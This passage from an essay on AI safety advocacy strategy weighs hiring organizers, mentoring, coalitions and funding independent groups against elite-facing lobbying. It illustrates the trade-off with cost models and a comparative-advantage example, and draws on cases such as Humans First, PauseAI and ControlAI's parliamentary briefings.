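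| Approach | Who decides | Cost | Speed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | The employer, and increasingly the organizer | $100,000 a year for each organizer | Months | The organizer and the employer want different things |
| Mentoring | The community's own members | $5,000 a year for each learner | About a year | Learners gain skills but still know only people like themselves |
| Coalition | Each partner, for its own members | Mostly staff time | Months of talks, then fast | Partners lend their names but not their members |
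| Funding independent groups | The group that gets the money | Up to $1 million a year for a new team | Fast if the group already exists | The group pursues other goals, or looks bought |

### How many organizers a movement would need

Suppose a movement wants 10,000 active volunteers in 500 groups of 20. If a paid organizer can look after ten groups, the movement needs 50 organizers. At $100,000 each for pay, taxes and travel, they would cost about $5 million a year.

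All of these figures are invented. The least certain is probably the number of groups per organizer, and doubling it would halve the cost.

| Groups per organizer | Organizers for 500 groups | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | $10 million |
| 10 | 50 | $5 million |
| 20 | 25 | $2.5 million |

Real organizations differ widely in how many local groups each organizer supports. Obama's 2012 campaign had 10,000 neighbourhood teams and well over a thousand paid field organizers, so each organizer had fewer than ten teams on average, but the campaign was in a hurry and had plenty of money. Citizens' Climate Lobby has several hundred chapters and only several dozen employees, many of whom do other work, and it relies on volunteers to coordinate whole regions. It probably has more than ten chapters for each employee who supports them. This rough comparison can't confirm the figure of ten,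 but it suggests that ten is plausible.

Volunteer leaders account for much of the difference. Obama's campaign had about three per team. At that rate, 500 groups would need about 1,500, and paid organizers would spend most of their time finding and coaching them.

PauseAI's British chapter has imagined a movement of this size. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a review of the chapter's work, describes a scenario in which 10,000 dedicated volunteers lobby Parliament, with 20 in each MP's constituency. Britain has 650 constituencies, so that would take 13,000 people. With one group per constituency and ten groups per organizer, the chapter would need 65 organizers. Its entire budget, about £100,000 a year, would pay for one or two.

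Fifty organizers would be nearly twice as many people as PauseAI and Encode employed in 2025, but less than 5% of everyone then working on AI safety. At $5 million a year, they would cost about 25 times what PauseAI has spent in an average year. The $22.7 million that Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI in October 2026 would pay for them for four and a half years.

PauseAI couldn't use 50 organizers yet. About 2,400 people a year apply to volunteer. If a tenth of them stayed active, they would fill 12 groups of 20, enough work for one or two organizers. If better organizing kept half of them active, they would fill 60 groups, enough work for six organizers. Hiring a handful of organizers first would make more sense, and PauseAI could decide whether to hire more after seeing how many volunteers they keep.

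### Hiring experienced organizers

Humans First is the most ambitious attempt so far. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, two people from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) incorporated it in January 2026, and CAIS lent it money to start. It launched in March as a nonpartisan group with separate coalitions for the left and the right.

The new group hired people with far more experience than anyone at PauseAI. Alex McCoy, who led the left coalition, had managed hundreds of staff in eight states for a 2024 campaign to register young voters, according to a biography published by Public Citizen, an American consumer group. Jeremy Ornstein, the group's movement strategist, had been a key organizer in the climate group Sunrise Movement for four years. Amy Kremer, who led the right coalition, had organized some of the first protests of the Tea Party,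 the conservative movement of 2009, and then run its national bus tours.

CAIS found Kremer partly by asking other organizers. Brendan Steinhauser, who had worked in the Tea Party and now leads another AI safety group, recommended her because she could gather large numbers of ordinary people and talk to the press. A researcher who has never run a campaign may struggle to tell whether an organizer is good or just confident, and someone who has worked with the candidate can help.

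These hires produced events quickly, whereas PauseAI had taken nearly three years to run its first campaign across chapters. About 75 people came to a meeting in a Manhattan church hall in March, and NBC News reported that they ranged from Trump supporters to progressive environmentalists. In July, Humans First called a national day of protest against data centres. In September, Kremer led an anti-data-centre bus tour through important midterm states, according to *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers* (Talcott, 2026).

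But Transformer's reporter found little sign of new organizing at one of the July protests, in Kenilworth, New Jersey. The more than 30 people who marched were already fighting the data centre at council meetings, and those who spoke to the reporter knew almost nothing about Humans First except its name. Renee Spaziani, who helped to organize the protest, learned only that day that Kremer had helped to organize the rally before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Some progressives had already emailed Spaziani with concerns about the group's politics. Kremer gave residents a useful national event to join, but they had organized themselves. She told Transformer that Humans First would soon train grassroots organizers more deliberately.

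Humans in Control went further and put an experienced organizer in charge. In August 2026, Jon Warnow, who co-founded the climate group 350.org and helped organize the People's Climate March, replaced Vael Gates as executive director. Gates had founded Humans in Control about seven months earlier. The group explained that Warnow had much deeper experience of building a grassroots organization over several years, and that Gates would look for a more suitable role.

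Warnow had become worried about advanced AI before finding the group, and worked closely with Gates and the staff before taking over. This gave both sides a chance to find out whether they agreed while it was still easy to back out. The group says its mission and main strategy haven't changed. Its paid staff recruit and train volunteer leaders, who then build their own teams, which is what Han calls organizing. The group says it is too early to know whether volunteers will stay, take on real responsibility and run teams without close help from staff.

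Felix De Simone's move from environmental policy to PauseAI US has lasted longer. A potential donor asked why anyone should expect him to be good at lobbying, and what he could add when other AI safety groups already talked to Congress. De Simone replied that some of those groups focused on domestic rules, while PauseAI US argued for an international treaty. He came from outside the field and adopted its most demanding proposal. But his background was in policy, so his case is better evidence that outsiders can fit in than that experienced organizers can.

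PauseAI promoted Maxime Fournes, who led its French chapter, to chief executive in December 2025. He had been a machine learning engineer before leading the chapter, according to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*. PauseAI's organizing director is Irina Tavera. When PauseAI advertised for a director in Britain, it asked for proven leadership in community organizing or activism, and for experience managing volunteers and mentoring leaders. It evidently knows which skills it needs, but £100,000 a year doesn't leave much to attract someone who already has them.

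Hiring can also go wrong quickly. CAIS made John Sherman its director of public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after podcast clips spread in which he called burning down the labs the "proper reaction" to the AI race. As Transformer reported, CAIS said the remark didn't reflect its values. Sherman regretted the wording and said he had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down.

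If Sherman made the remarks before CAIS hired him, as the timing suggests, it could have avoided the embarrassment by spending a few hours listening to old episodes. But organizers who have spent years in angry movements have usually said something that looks bad in a clip, and an AI safety group that responds by rejecting them all will end up with people who have never spoken to an angry crowd. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety (2026) appointed Rochelle Nadhiri, who had worked at Robinhood and Meta, as head of public engagement. Nadhiri's background in communications and public affairs should help CAIS explain its research to a wide audience, which is a different job from building local groups.

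Groups that want to hire organizers may find it easier than usual in December 2026, because American campaigns lay off most of their field staff after an election and the midterms were in November. Those laid off include many who have just spent a year recruiting volunteers in towns where the AI safety community knows nobody.

### Learning from organizers

One advocate of grassroots work has proposed a programme to match AI safety people who want to organize with experienced activists who could mentor them and guide their tactics. The advocate points out that effective altruists already know such activists through animal advocacy. PauseAI has also planned to pay experts in community organizing and protest for advice, though this was one item in a long list.

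Mentoring is cheap. If an organizer earning $100,000 a year spends half their working time coaching ten people, for about two hours a week each, the coaching costs $5,000 a year per learner. The learners also keep control, because they can ignore their mentor. This may be a weakness, since they may print a slogan even after their mentor tells them it's hopeless.

Mentoring could greatly reduce the number of outsiders the community needs. If ten experienced organizers each supervised four apprentices, together they would make up the 50 in the illustration, and the community would have to recruit only ten people from other movements. For the first year or so, the apprentices would do less than experienced organizers, and some would leave.

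The bigger problem is that a programmer who learns to organize still mostly knows programmers. A mentor can teach someone to hold a good first conversation with a nurse, but can't easily introduce them to nurses. Choosing apprentices from outside the field would solve this, and a few of PauseAI's newer volunteers, such as the Australian maths teacher, would qualify.

### Forming coalitions

Unions and churches can supply organizers, such as nurses. They also have meeting rooms, mailing lists and people who are used to running things, as the atomic scientists found in 1945. But each organization still decides what its own members will do.

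The Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, which an experienced activist founded in 2026, is trying this approach. Its members include the effective altruism group at Carnegie Mellon University, a student Democratic group at the University of Pittsburgh and two unions with about 1,000 members each. It wants to connect AI safety specialists with the public and to win a treaty between the United States and China. One supporter hopes it might make Pennsylvania's senators a little more concerned about AI safety.

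If 1% of the union members became active, the coalition would gain 20 people, or one group in the illustration. Those 20 would have colleagues whom no AI researcher knows, though 20 may seem few for two unions. Copying the coalition elsewhere may be difficult, because its founder already had personal and professional ties to organizations outside the field. The Democratic group could also make the coalition less welcoming to Republicans, whom it will need if it wants to influence both of the state's senators, since one is a Republican.

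National organizations can offer many more people. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders, alongside PauseAI and ControlAI. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute invited people to the meeting that preceded the declaration. Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union told The Verge that she had talked with him a lot over several months, and that the two organizations had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it."

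The teachers' union has about 1.8 million members. If 1% became active, that would add 18,000 volunteers, nearly twice as many as in the illustration. But a union can endorse a declaration without asking its members to do anything, and most may never hear of it. An AI safety group would learn more about the union's commitment by asking to speak at ten local branches.

Coalitions can fill a march faster. PauseAI and Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with AI's existing harms, contributed equal numbers to the London march of February 2026, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, so each brought about 150 people and doubled the crowd the other would have had. But an alliance for one event doesn't oblige anyone to return for the next, and by December Pull the Plug was marching with Extinction Rebellion instead.

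PauseAI has also tried to recruit through Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members. Someone who worked at PauseAI for about a year persuaded the group's organizers to share PauseAI's material, but nobody responded. A few media campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. The former worker had expected people to join because of other worries and come to worry about extinction later, as some people go vegan for the environment and then start to care about animals. The former worker now thinks PauseAI should put extinction first in everything it does.

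The experience is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks. Most members of a large Facebook group never see a given post. If 2% saw this one and one in a thousand of those would normally join, PauseAI should have expected one or two recruits and had about a one in five chance of getting none. A shared post is also about the weakest form of invitation. PauseAI might have done better by asking the group's organizers to introduce it to five illustrators in London who had lost work to AI, and then asking the illustrators what they wanted.

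### Funding independent groups

Donors can also leave the organizing entirely to others. One member of the community suggested in 2025 that safety donors support groups that were already resisting AI for their own reasons, including voice actors, technology workers and Christians. These groups don't have to agree with each other. The writer hoped that supporting many of them would make AI less likely to become one party's issue.

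A new team costs more than an existing one. Sapiens First, which plans to organize voters against the concentration of power and for AI safety, is asking for $750,000 for its first nine months. That rate of $1 million a year is as much as ten organizers cost in the illustration. The group wants to start with local politicians and state governments, and its first goal is a set of executive orders from California's governor. Sapiens First points out that advocates of same-sex marriage also began locally, though they had organizations and members in many states before they won nationally.

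If a good group already exists and is short of staff, funding it may be the fastest way to get more organizing. Gates warns that moving money takes time, and that turning it into results takes more time. Donors would also have to overcome their reluctance to fund grassroots work.

Suspicion may be a harder obstacle. The same member of the community wrote that leaders who fight AI's present harms distrust people who befriend technology executives and take their money. In 2024, by this account, one fund suddenly cancelled a grant it had promised, for political reasons it didn't explain, and the recipient decided to have nothing more to do with the community. A funder could reduce the suspicion by paying for two years in advance and publishing the terms, but it would have to accept that the group might spend the second year on work the funder thinks unimportant.

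### Who ends up in control

Experienced organizers have their own priorities and are good at persuading people to share them. A PauseAI sympathizer passed on a version of this worry from a private group chat. According to the chat, campaigners for a pause are gathering a lot of public support but aren't especially skilled politicians. More skilled politicians will notice the support and take charge of it, and there's no reason to expect them to want what the founders wanted.

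The chat's example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to regulate American railways, but which may have ended up helping them limit competition. AI companies could similarly set up an impressive-looking body to regulate themselves and get it a seat on the panel that decides which research is allowed. They could then ban everyone else's research while the public thought it had won.

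One reader replied that even this would slow the race, because fewer companies would be in it. The sympathizer answered that it could be worse than doing nothing, because it could leave the remaining companies more powerful or put China alone in the lead. Someone in the chat preferred private diplomacy, which outsiders can't take over so easily. But the AI companies have more lobbyists and better access than any safety group, so private talks aren't obviously safer.

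A better reply is that the public will organize around AI with or without the safety community. A commenter from the French centre CeSIA thought a popular movement was unavoidable, and that if PauseAI didn't lead it, another group would, perhaps over jobs or copyright. The votes against data centres in November 2026 support this. If skilled politicians will lead the public's anger anyway, the safety community can't prevent a takeover by staying away.

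PauseAI has tried to guard against this danger. Every chapter adopts a charter with the same mission, values and public positions. A chapter can add to these, but if it contradicts them it can lose its licence to use the name. Chapters also pass important press requests up to the international team. The demand is also in the name, which the British chapter considers a good protection against distortion. A group called PauseAI would find it awkward to campaign for anything much weaker.

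These rules would work best against a single rogue chapter. They wouldn't stop its volunteers from leaving with their contacts and starting again under a new name, or help if the international leadership changed course. PauseAI's other answer is to recruit more politically competent people, which it probably should do, although they are also the people most capable of taking it over.

Humans First is the closest thing to a test of this kind of recruiting. Soon after its launch, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, shared an article that called it a front for effective altruists. In April the group became purely conservative, with Kremer as its chair. The next month, the Washington Examiner still asked in *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) whether she was the "witting or unwitting" face of the effective altruists' movement. Kremer told Transformer that she hadn't known what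 effective altruism was until a couple of months earlier.

The nonpartisan founders lost a lot. Joe Allen, the conservative writer who had helped conceive the group, left because of the split. The left coalition was supposed to become a separate organization, and McCoy worked on this before leaving too. Humans First then turned to opposing data centres, although stopping them locally would do little to slow AI. It hadn't repaid CAIS's loan by the summer, but the loan didn't let CAIS choose Humans First's campaigns.

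Even so, "takeover" may be too strong. CAIS wanted someone who could bring conservatives into the debate, and Kremer has done so. She has also met members of Congress to argue for AI safety more broadly. Attacks from technology investors and their allies seem to have pushed the group to drop its left wing at least as much as her preferences did. Kremer's explanation is that her supporters and McCoy's disagree about Trump, and that people won't follow a leader who seems too close to the other side. If she is right, the mistake was to put both coalitions in one organization.

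McCoy thinks the community has to share control anyway. He told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together." He expects jobs, surveillance, children and data centres to bring hundreds of people to a protest, which talk of extinction among rich men in San Francisco won't do. He calls these issues symptoms of a disease that also worries the safety community, which is that a few unaccountable investors and executives are gathering enormous power.

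Anton Leicht fears a movement that takes on everyone's concerns will drop the one it most needs to keep, extinction risk. He also thinks a badly run movement could waste the community's two best assets, its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. McCoy answers that Congress will pass some AI legislation anyway, and that whoever has organized voters behind them will shape it.

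McCoy is probably right that a small community can't win alone, but his metaphor of symptoms and disease obscures a real disagreement. A law that made AI companies fully accountable to voters would treat the disease as he describes it, but voters might still tell the companies to build superintelligence. A community that wants to keep superintelligence from being built has to decide which parts of its campaign others may change.

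Suppose a group has 1,000 members who put extinction first, and its new organizers bring in 9,000 who put jobs first. If every member has a vote, the newcomers have 90% of the votes, enough to change the charter even if changes require 80% approval. The original members could keep a veto, but Han found that volunteers were more active where they had a real say. PauseAI's compromise is to fix the demand and let chapters decide almost everything else. An organizer could then spend a year holding meetings about lost jobs, as long as the group still asked for a pause.

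A coalition of separate organizations avoids some of this, because a union doesn't have to give up its priorities to work with PauseAI. The eighteen partners in October's walkout all backed a freeze and kept their own members. The partners could also agree beforehand how to respond if a politician offers only part of what they want. For example, a union might be free to accept a law against automated dismissals as long as it didn't call the matter settled, and the AI safety group would carry on without accusing the union of selling out.

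## The comparative advantage case for elite-facing work

In a coalition, each partner can focus on what it does best, which for AI safety specialists may not be organizing. Officials want to know how AI models fail and what a workable rule would look like, and few people outside the field can tell them. The specialists might therefore do the most good by briefing officials and leaving the organizing to others, even if they turned out to be good organizers.

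### A worked example

Suppose that in one year a researcher can do either 10 units of elite-facing work, such as briefing officials and drafting laws, or 7 units of organizing. An organizer can do either 2 units of elite-facing work or 6 of organizing. The researcher is better at both, but gives up 10/7, or about 1.43, units of elite-facing work for each unit of organizing, while the organizer gives up only 2/6, or about 0.33.

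If each splits the year evenly between the two kinds of work, together they do 6 units of elite-facing work and 6.5 of organizing. If the organizer organizes all year and the researcher spends about 7% of the year helping, they still do 6.5 units of organizing, but about 9.3 of elite-facing work. The economist David Ricardo used the same reasoning in 1817 to show that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them makes everything with less labour.

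Researchers would probably do less than the 7 units of organizing assumed in the example, because they mostly know people like themselves. A lower figure strengthens the case for specializing. If a researcher could do only 3 units, each unit of organizing would mean giving up 3.3 units of elite-facing work.

However, the argument also requires that organizers be available and that extra briefings can make up for missing public support.

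### When there are no organizers to hire

Suppose results depend on whichever is smaller, the amount of elite-facing work or the amount of organizing. A minister who is convinced of a policy won't act without voters' support, and angry voters won't get a useful law unless somebody can draft one. If ten researchers all brief officials, they produce 100 units of elite-facing work but no organizing, and so they get no results.

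Suppose each of ten researchers can do either 10 units of elite-facing work or 7 units of organizing. If *n* of them organize, the group does 10 × (10 − *n*) units of elite-facing work and 7 × *n* units of organizing. The two are equal when *n* is about 5.9, at about 41 units each. Hiring organizers from outside lets the researchers go back to briefing officials.

| Organizers hired | Researchers who should organize | Units of each kind of work |
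|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9 | 41 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 59 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 76 |
| 17 | 0 | 100 |

If each researcher could do only 3 units of organizing a year, nearly eight of the ten would have to organize, and the group would produce only about 23 units of each kind of work. Being bad at organizing is a good reason to leave it to others only if other people are available to do it.

Counting only the smaller output is a strong assumption. If results depend on the product of the two outputs, five of the ten researchers should organize. If the outputs add up, all ten should keep briefing officials unless a unit of organizing is worth more than 1.43 units of elite-facing work.

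Governments sometimes act without much public pressure. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that countries agreed to restrict human cloning without a strong constituency demanding it, but they think the incentives to build AI are too strong for this to happen again. *The current bottleneck is political will* also argues that political support is needed, using a detailed plan for managing advanced AI that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026. The whole plan depends on an agreement between the United States and China by 2029, which better research alone can't produce.

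The community can hire some organizers, but not as many as it would like. Few experienced organizers have chosen to work on catastrophic risk from AI, and a group like PauseAI could supervise only a handful at first.

Within those limits, researchers can pay for organizing instead of doing it. If an organizer costs $100,000 a year and does 6 units of organizing, a researcher would need about 86% of a year to do the same work. Paying the organizer is therefore better if a researcher's year is worth more than about $117,000 to the field. Five researchers could each give $20,000 to cover the organizer's cost and keep briefing officials full time.

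People also learn, so the figures in the example would change. A researcher may not start at 10 units of elite-facing work, because someone who has studied language models for years may never have met a legislator. Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, describes moving from a senior safety scientist role in the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio's research group to briefing Canadian lawmakers for ControlAI in July 2025. By November 2026 he had briefed more than 135 of them, nearly a third of the Canadian parliament, and more than 40 parliamentarians publicly supported ControlAI's statement. Nobody could have known his figure for elite-facing work before he tried, and the same is true of most researchers' figure for organizing.

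### Leicht on credibility

Leicht wants to keep the community out of organizing partly because he worries that a movement can't easily change its demands. He also thinks that if the community sponsored a movement, it would endanger the two assets its elite-facing work relies on, its experts' credibility and spontaneous public support.

He argues that politicians treat protests and phone calls as a sample of what many other people think. A senator doesn't much care about the 5,000 votes of an anti-AI group's members, but may guess that far more voters agree with them. If the senator learns that a donor paid to recruit those 5,000 people, the senator can no longer rely on that guess.

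Leicht's example is the 2025 defeat of a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which 99 senators voted to strike. He credits public opposition that looked genuine and reached senators through Senator Marsha Blackburn and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. If safety groups had spent the previous year organizing on the populist right, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed that opposition as the work of a few donors. Senior Trump administration officials were already watching where safety groups got their money. PauseAI also campaigned against the moratorium, but Leicht thinks its role was too small for anyone to use it to discredit the other opponents.

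Protests could discredit experts by association. Most officials know little about AI safety, so a protest on the evening news could be what they remember about it. Research on environmental protest suggests that radicals can help moderates, but Leicht thinks this works only if people can tell the two apart. That would be hard if the same donors funded both.

He would rather have a variety of narrow groups, each representing particular people on an issue they already care about. His model is Encode, whose young members have campaigned for laws against sexual images of children. Other groups could represent workers worried about their jobs or artists worried about copyright. They could provide political support in one policy fight after another, and a mistake by one of them would be less likely to embarrass the safety organizations.

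Events since he wrote this in September 2025 support only part of the argument. Critics called Humans First a front for effective altruists soon after its launch, but suspicion of this one sponsored group doesn't seem to have discredited everyone else. Public concern about AI kept rising, and voters backed limits on data centres in nearly every local ballot in November 2026.

Narrow groups also face suspicion. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode about possible links to Elon Musk, with whom OpenAI was in a legal dispute. Encode denied that Musk funded it.

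The argument about samples is also weaker for organizing than for mobilizing. It matters who prompted a thousand form emails, but twenty constituents who meet regularly with their representative can still vote, even if a donor paid the organizer who brought them together.

### Moyer's four roles and McCoy's reply

PauseAI's answer to Leicht is that a movement needs several kinds of organization at once. It borrows a scheme from Bill Moyer, an American activist and strategist who distinguished four roles in a successful movement. Da Rui and Fournes apply them to AI as follows:

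- Citizens understand the danger and treat concern about it as normal. This role includes communicators such as Rob Miles and scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton.
- Change agents organize citizens into a visible constituency, which is the job PauseAI wants.
- Reformers brief politicians and draft policy from within the system, as ControlAI and MIRI do.
- Rebels force the subject onto the agenda through defiance. Da Rui and Fournes place groups that build on general anger about AI here, and keep their distance from them.

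Moyer thought that movements tend to stall when one role is missing or crowds out the others. Da Rui and Fournes call his scheme a practitioner's rule of thumb. It doesn't show that AI researchers in particular should organize, since a researcher could accept all of it, keep briefing officials and donate to PauseAI.

They also list five conditions for an international pause. The public has to want it, and enough experts and other influential people have to agree that it is responsible. Several major governments need the political will, specialists need a technical plan ready, and somebody has to be able to turn a crisis into action. PauseAI hopes to help with public demand, political will and readiness for a crisis, and leaves most of the rest to experts and policy groups. If a pause needs all five, progress depends on the weakest, much as in the example where only the smaller output counts.

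Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, explains why politicians who privately agree may still do nothing. Clients forgive a fund manager who loses money when everyone else does, but they leave one who loses money when others don't. A politician who warns about superintelligence before it's respectable takes the same kind of risk. A visible movement makes that politician less isolated, but so does a list of a hundred colleagues who have signed the same statement. Elite-facing work can therefore give politicians cover, as organizing does.

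Alex McCoy told Transformer that Leicht's view was "emblematic of the sort of anti-politics" that he thinks will leave the AI safety community without a say in Congress. This criticism is fair to someone who publishes a report and waits for officials to read it, but less fair to a lobbyist who finds sponsors for a bill and counts the votes. Leicht told Transformer that there was "a huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else and that he had no solution.

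### Three researchers for every advocate

The community may not be doing much of the elite-facing work that the argument assumes. In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that has since closed, reviewed the websites and staff biographies of organizations working on American AI governance. He counted about 203 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates, and was confident that the true ratio was between three and four researchers per advocate.

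His count left out technical researchers, government employees, the 22 staff of Epoch AI and his own staff of ten. He judged people's jobs partly by title, and he kept the list of names semi-private, so outsiders can't easily check the count. He also had a stake in the answer, since most of the field's institutional donors had turned his group down.

He argues that a supporting job is worth more when there are more people to support. One surveyor can help a thousand builders use a large site well. But if a site has five surveyors and one builder, one of the surveyors should learn to build, even if it takes six months. He compares governance researchers to the surveyors because their papers change nothing until someone takes them to a lawmaker.

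Some researchers brief officials too, but he doesn't think this changes the ratio of researchers to advocates much. If 200 researchers each spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and were half as effective as specialists, they would add the equivalent of 10 advocates. There would still be nearly three researchers for each advocate.

The surveyor analogy has a weakness, because a surveyor's map is useful on only one site, whereas hundreds of advocates in many countries can use one good proposal. But this reuse also makes a large research staff harder to justify, because a proposal has to be written only once, while advocates have to meet each legislator separately.

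By "advocates" he mostly means people who handle government relations and communications, so his ratio supports more elite-facing advocacy, and mass organizing only indirectly. About 73 researchers would have to become advocates for the two groups to be equal in size. If most of them are better at explaining policy to congressional aides than at running community meetings, their comparative advantage is in elite-facing work.

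### The 2023 executive order and SB 1047

Some of the community's biggest early successes depended on expertise and access. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government when they were training the most powerful AI models and to share the results of safety tests. There was little public pressure for these particular rules. Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a research institute with large grants from Open Philanthropy, had helped draft the order. So money mattered too, mainly because it paid for experts.

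President Trump had promised to repeal the order and did so on his first day in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. He had little to fear from voters, few of whom had heard of the order's safety rules. The order was also vulnerable because any president can cancel a predecessor's executive order. But the government's AI safety institute survived the repeal. It was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept testing models.

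California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to write and follow safety plans, and let the state sue them over catastrophes. Specialists helped write the bill, and Hinton and Bengio gave it scientific authority. Both houses passed it by wide margins in August 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

Polls found majorities in favour of the bill, though critics thought some of the questions were slanted. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also urged Newsom to sign it. But telling a pollster you support a bill takes little effort, and Newsom had no reason to think that many Californians would vote against him over a veto.

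Newsom then asked a panel of experts for advice. In September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Anthropic supported it. Experts could evidently shape a law the governor would sign, though they couldn't get him to sign the stronger one. Encode co-sponsored both bills, which somewhat supports Leicht's view that narrow groups can be useful.

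The fight over the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws was nearly the reverse. Technology companies had money and access but still lost an almost unanimous vote, because senators believed that voters and state officials would be angry. The moratorium's opponents only had to block a proposal, though, which is usually easier than passing one, and they didn't have to agree on what a good AI law would look like.

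### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI's work in Britain is easier to measure because the group counts its meetings and publishes its supporters' names. It started in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts. By May 2026, about three full-time advisers had persuaded 125 politicians to sign a statement on the danger of superintelligence. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster and the others in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Nearly half of the politicians the group met who weren't already supporters went on to sign.

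lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI’s parliamentary outreach?*, worked with a co-author to compare this with eight other British campaigns. ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year, or 31 for each adviser. Zero Hour, a small group that campaigns for a climate and nature bill, gained about 45 a year. Both writers belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI, and they disclose this. The campaigns also asked for very different things, from joining a caucus to backing a bill, so the ranking is rough.

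Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's plan, thinks the results prove that the field has been too concerned with looking respectable. He writes in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* that policy experts warned ControlAI not to mention extinction or superintelligence to politicians. ControlAI mentioned both and found that most lawmakers had never heard of the danger. Alfour thinks persuading them was easier than getting their attention, informing them, or finding something useful for them to do.

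The "spectre" in his title is a habit of finding cleverer and more comfortable things to do than telling people plainly about the danger. People who worry about extinction can fund Anthropic, test models or join a think tank that hardly mentions extinction, and each choice sounds sensible on its own. Of elite-facing work, he criticizes only the cautious kind. If experts can tell politicians that AI might kill everyone and still get half of them to sign a statement, the experts' credibility may be less fragile than Leicht fears, which would weaken part of his argument.

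Commenters doubted that signatures prove much. One counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112 supporters at the time, then looked up five of them and found that only one, Ben Lake, had said anything about superintelligence. Another distinguished "fake" political actions, such as signing a vague statement, from "real" ones, such as passing a law that stops companies making money. On this view, informing politicians is enough to get their signatures, but they need real conviction to pass such a law.

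Some supporters have since done more. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes moving on from raising awareness to asking for a ban on superintelligence. In September, Sobel introduced a bill for such a ban. Lake was due to lead the first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI that November (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). He wanted the government to restrict superintelligence and seek an international agreement (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*).

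More than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill, but his government declined, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Backbench bills rarely become law without ministers' support. The signatories included 15 former ministers, who know how government works and no longer risk losing a government job.

ControlAI also competes with the AI industry for officials' attention, and the industry has far better access to ministers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the industry about AI, compared with about one for ControlAI. In the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to one. ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers, who are easier to meet but can't decide government policy.

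The comparative advantage argument compares researchers with organizers but ignores their opponents. AI safety experts may be better at private briefings than at organizing, but AI companies can pay for hundreds more briefings. The companies can't easily win over a public that already distrusts them. The safety community might therefore gain more from organizing, despite being worse at it, if the companies are bad at it too.

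ControlAI has also tried some public pressure. Its British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza and the co-author credit with 5 to 10 of the signatures. If each email took one minute, they took about a month of full-time work in total. An adviser wins two or three signatures a month through briefings, so the emails would have been more productive. At five minutes each, they would have been somewhat less productive. Neither estimate includes the cost of finding the subscribers.

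The comparison also includes two campaigns with much larger results. Friends of the Earth got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs and built a coalition of more than 100 organizations before Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, held its own votes in individual constituencies. Lgonza and the co-author acknowledge that both campaigns built grassroots support. None of the campaigns in the comparison won a major law through private briefings alone, though two well-known successes aren't enough to show that grassroots support is necessary.

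Elite allies can have their own priorities, just as new recruits to a mass movement can. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, leads ControlAI's campaign to have superintelligence recognized as a security threat. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that her idea of success includes serious investment in Britain's own AI industry. Some people in ControlAI would presumably prefer less investment in AI.

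### Congress after September 2026

American lawmakers began asking for new rules within days of Jacob Coxon's warning, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). Expertise made the warning credible, and public attention gave lawmakers a reason to respond quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence that month, with prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026).

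Sanders had met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at MIRI's offices in February. Outsiders cannot tell how much those conversations influenced the bill, but his earlier call for a pause on data-centre construction had been about jobs and inequality. It is plausible that public anger made him want to act against AI companies and that experts helped make superintelligence one of his targets.

Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, counted 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic risk from AI seriously. An AI model graded the statements, and Amram then checked nearly all the senators but fewer of the House members. The total is impressive for a subject that few politicians discussed three years earlier. However, a serious statement does not mean a politician would vote for a strict law, and some of them were probably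 responding to the news rather than to a briefing.

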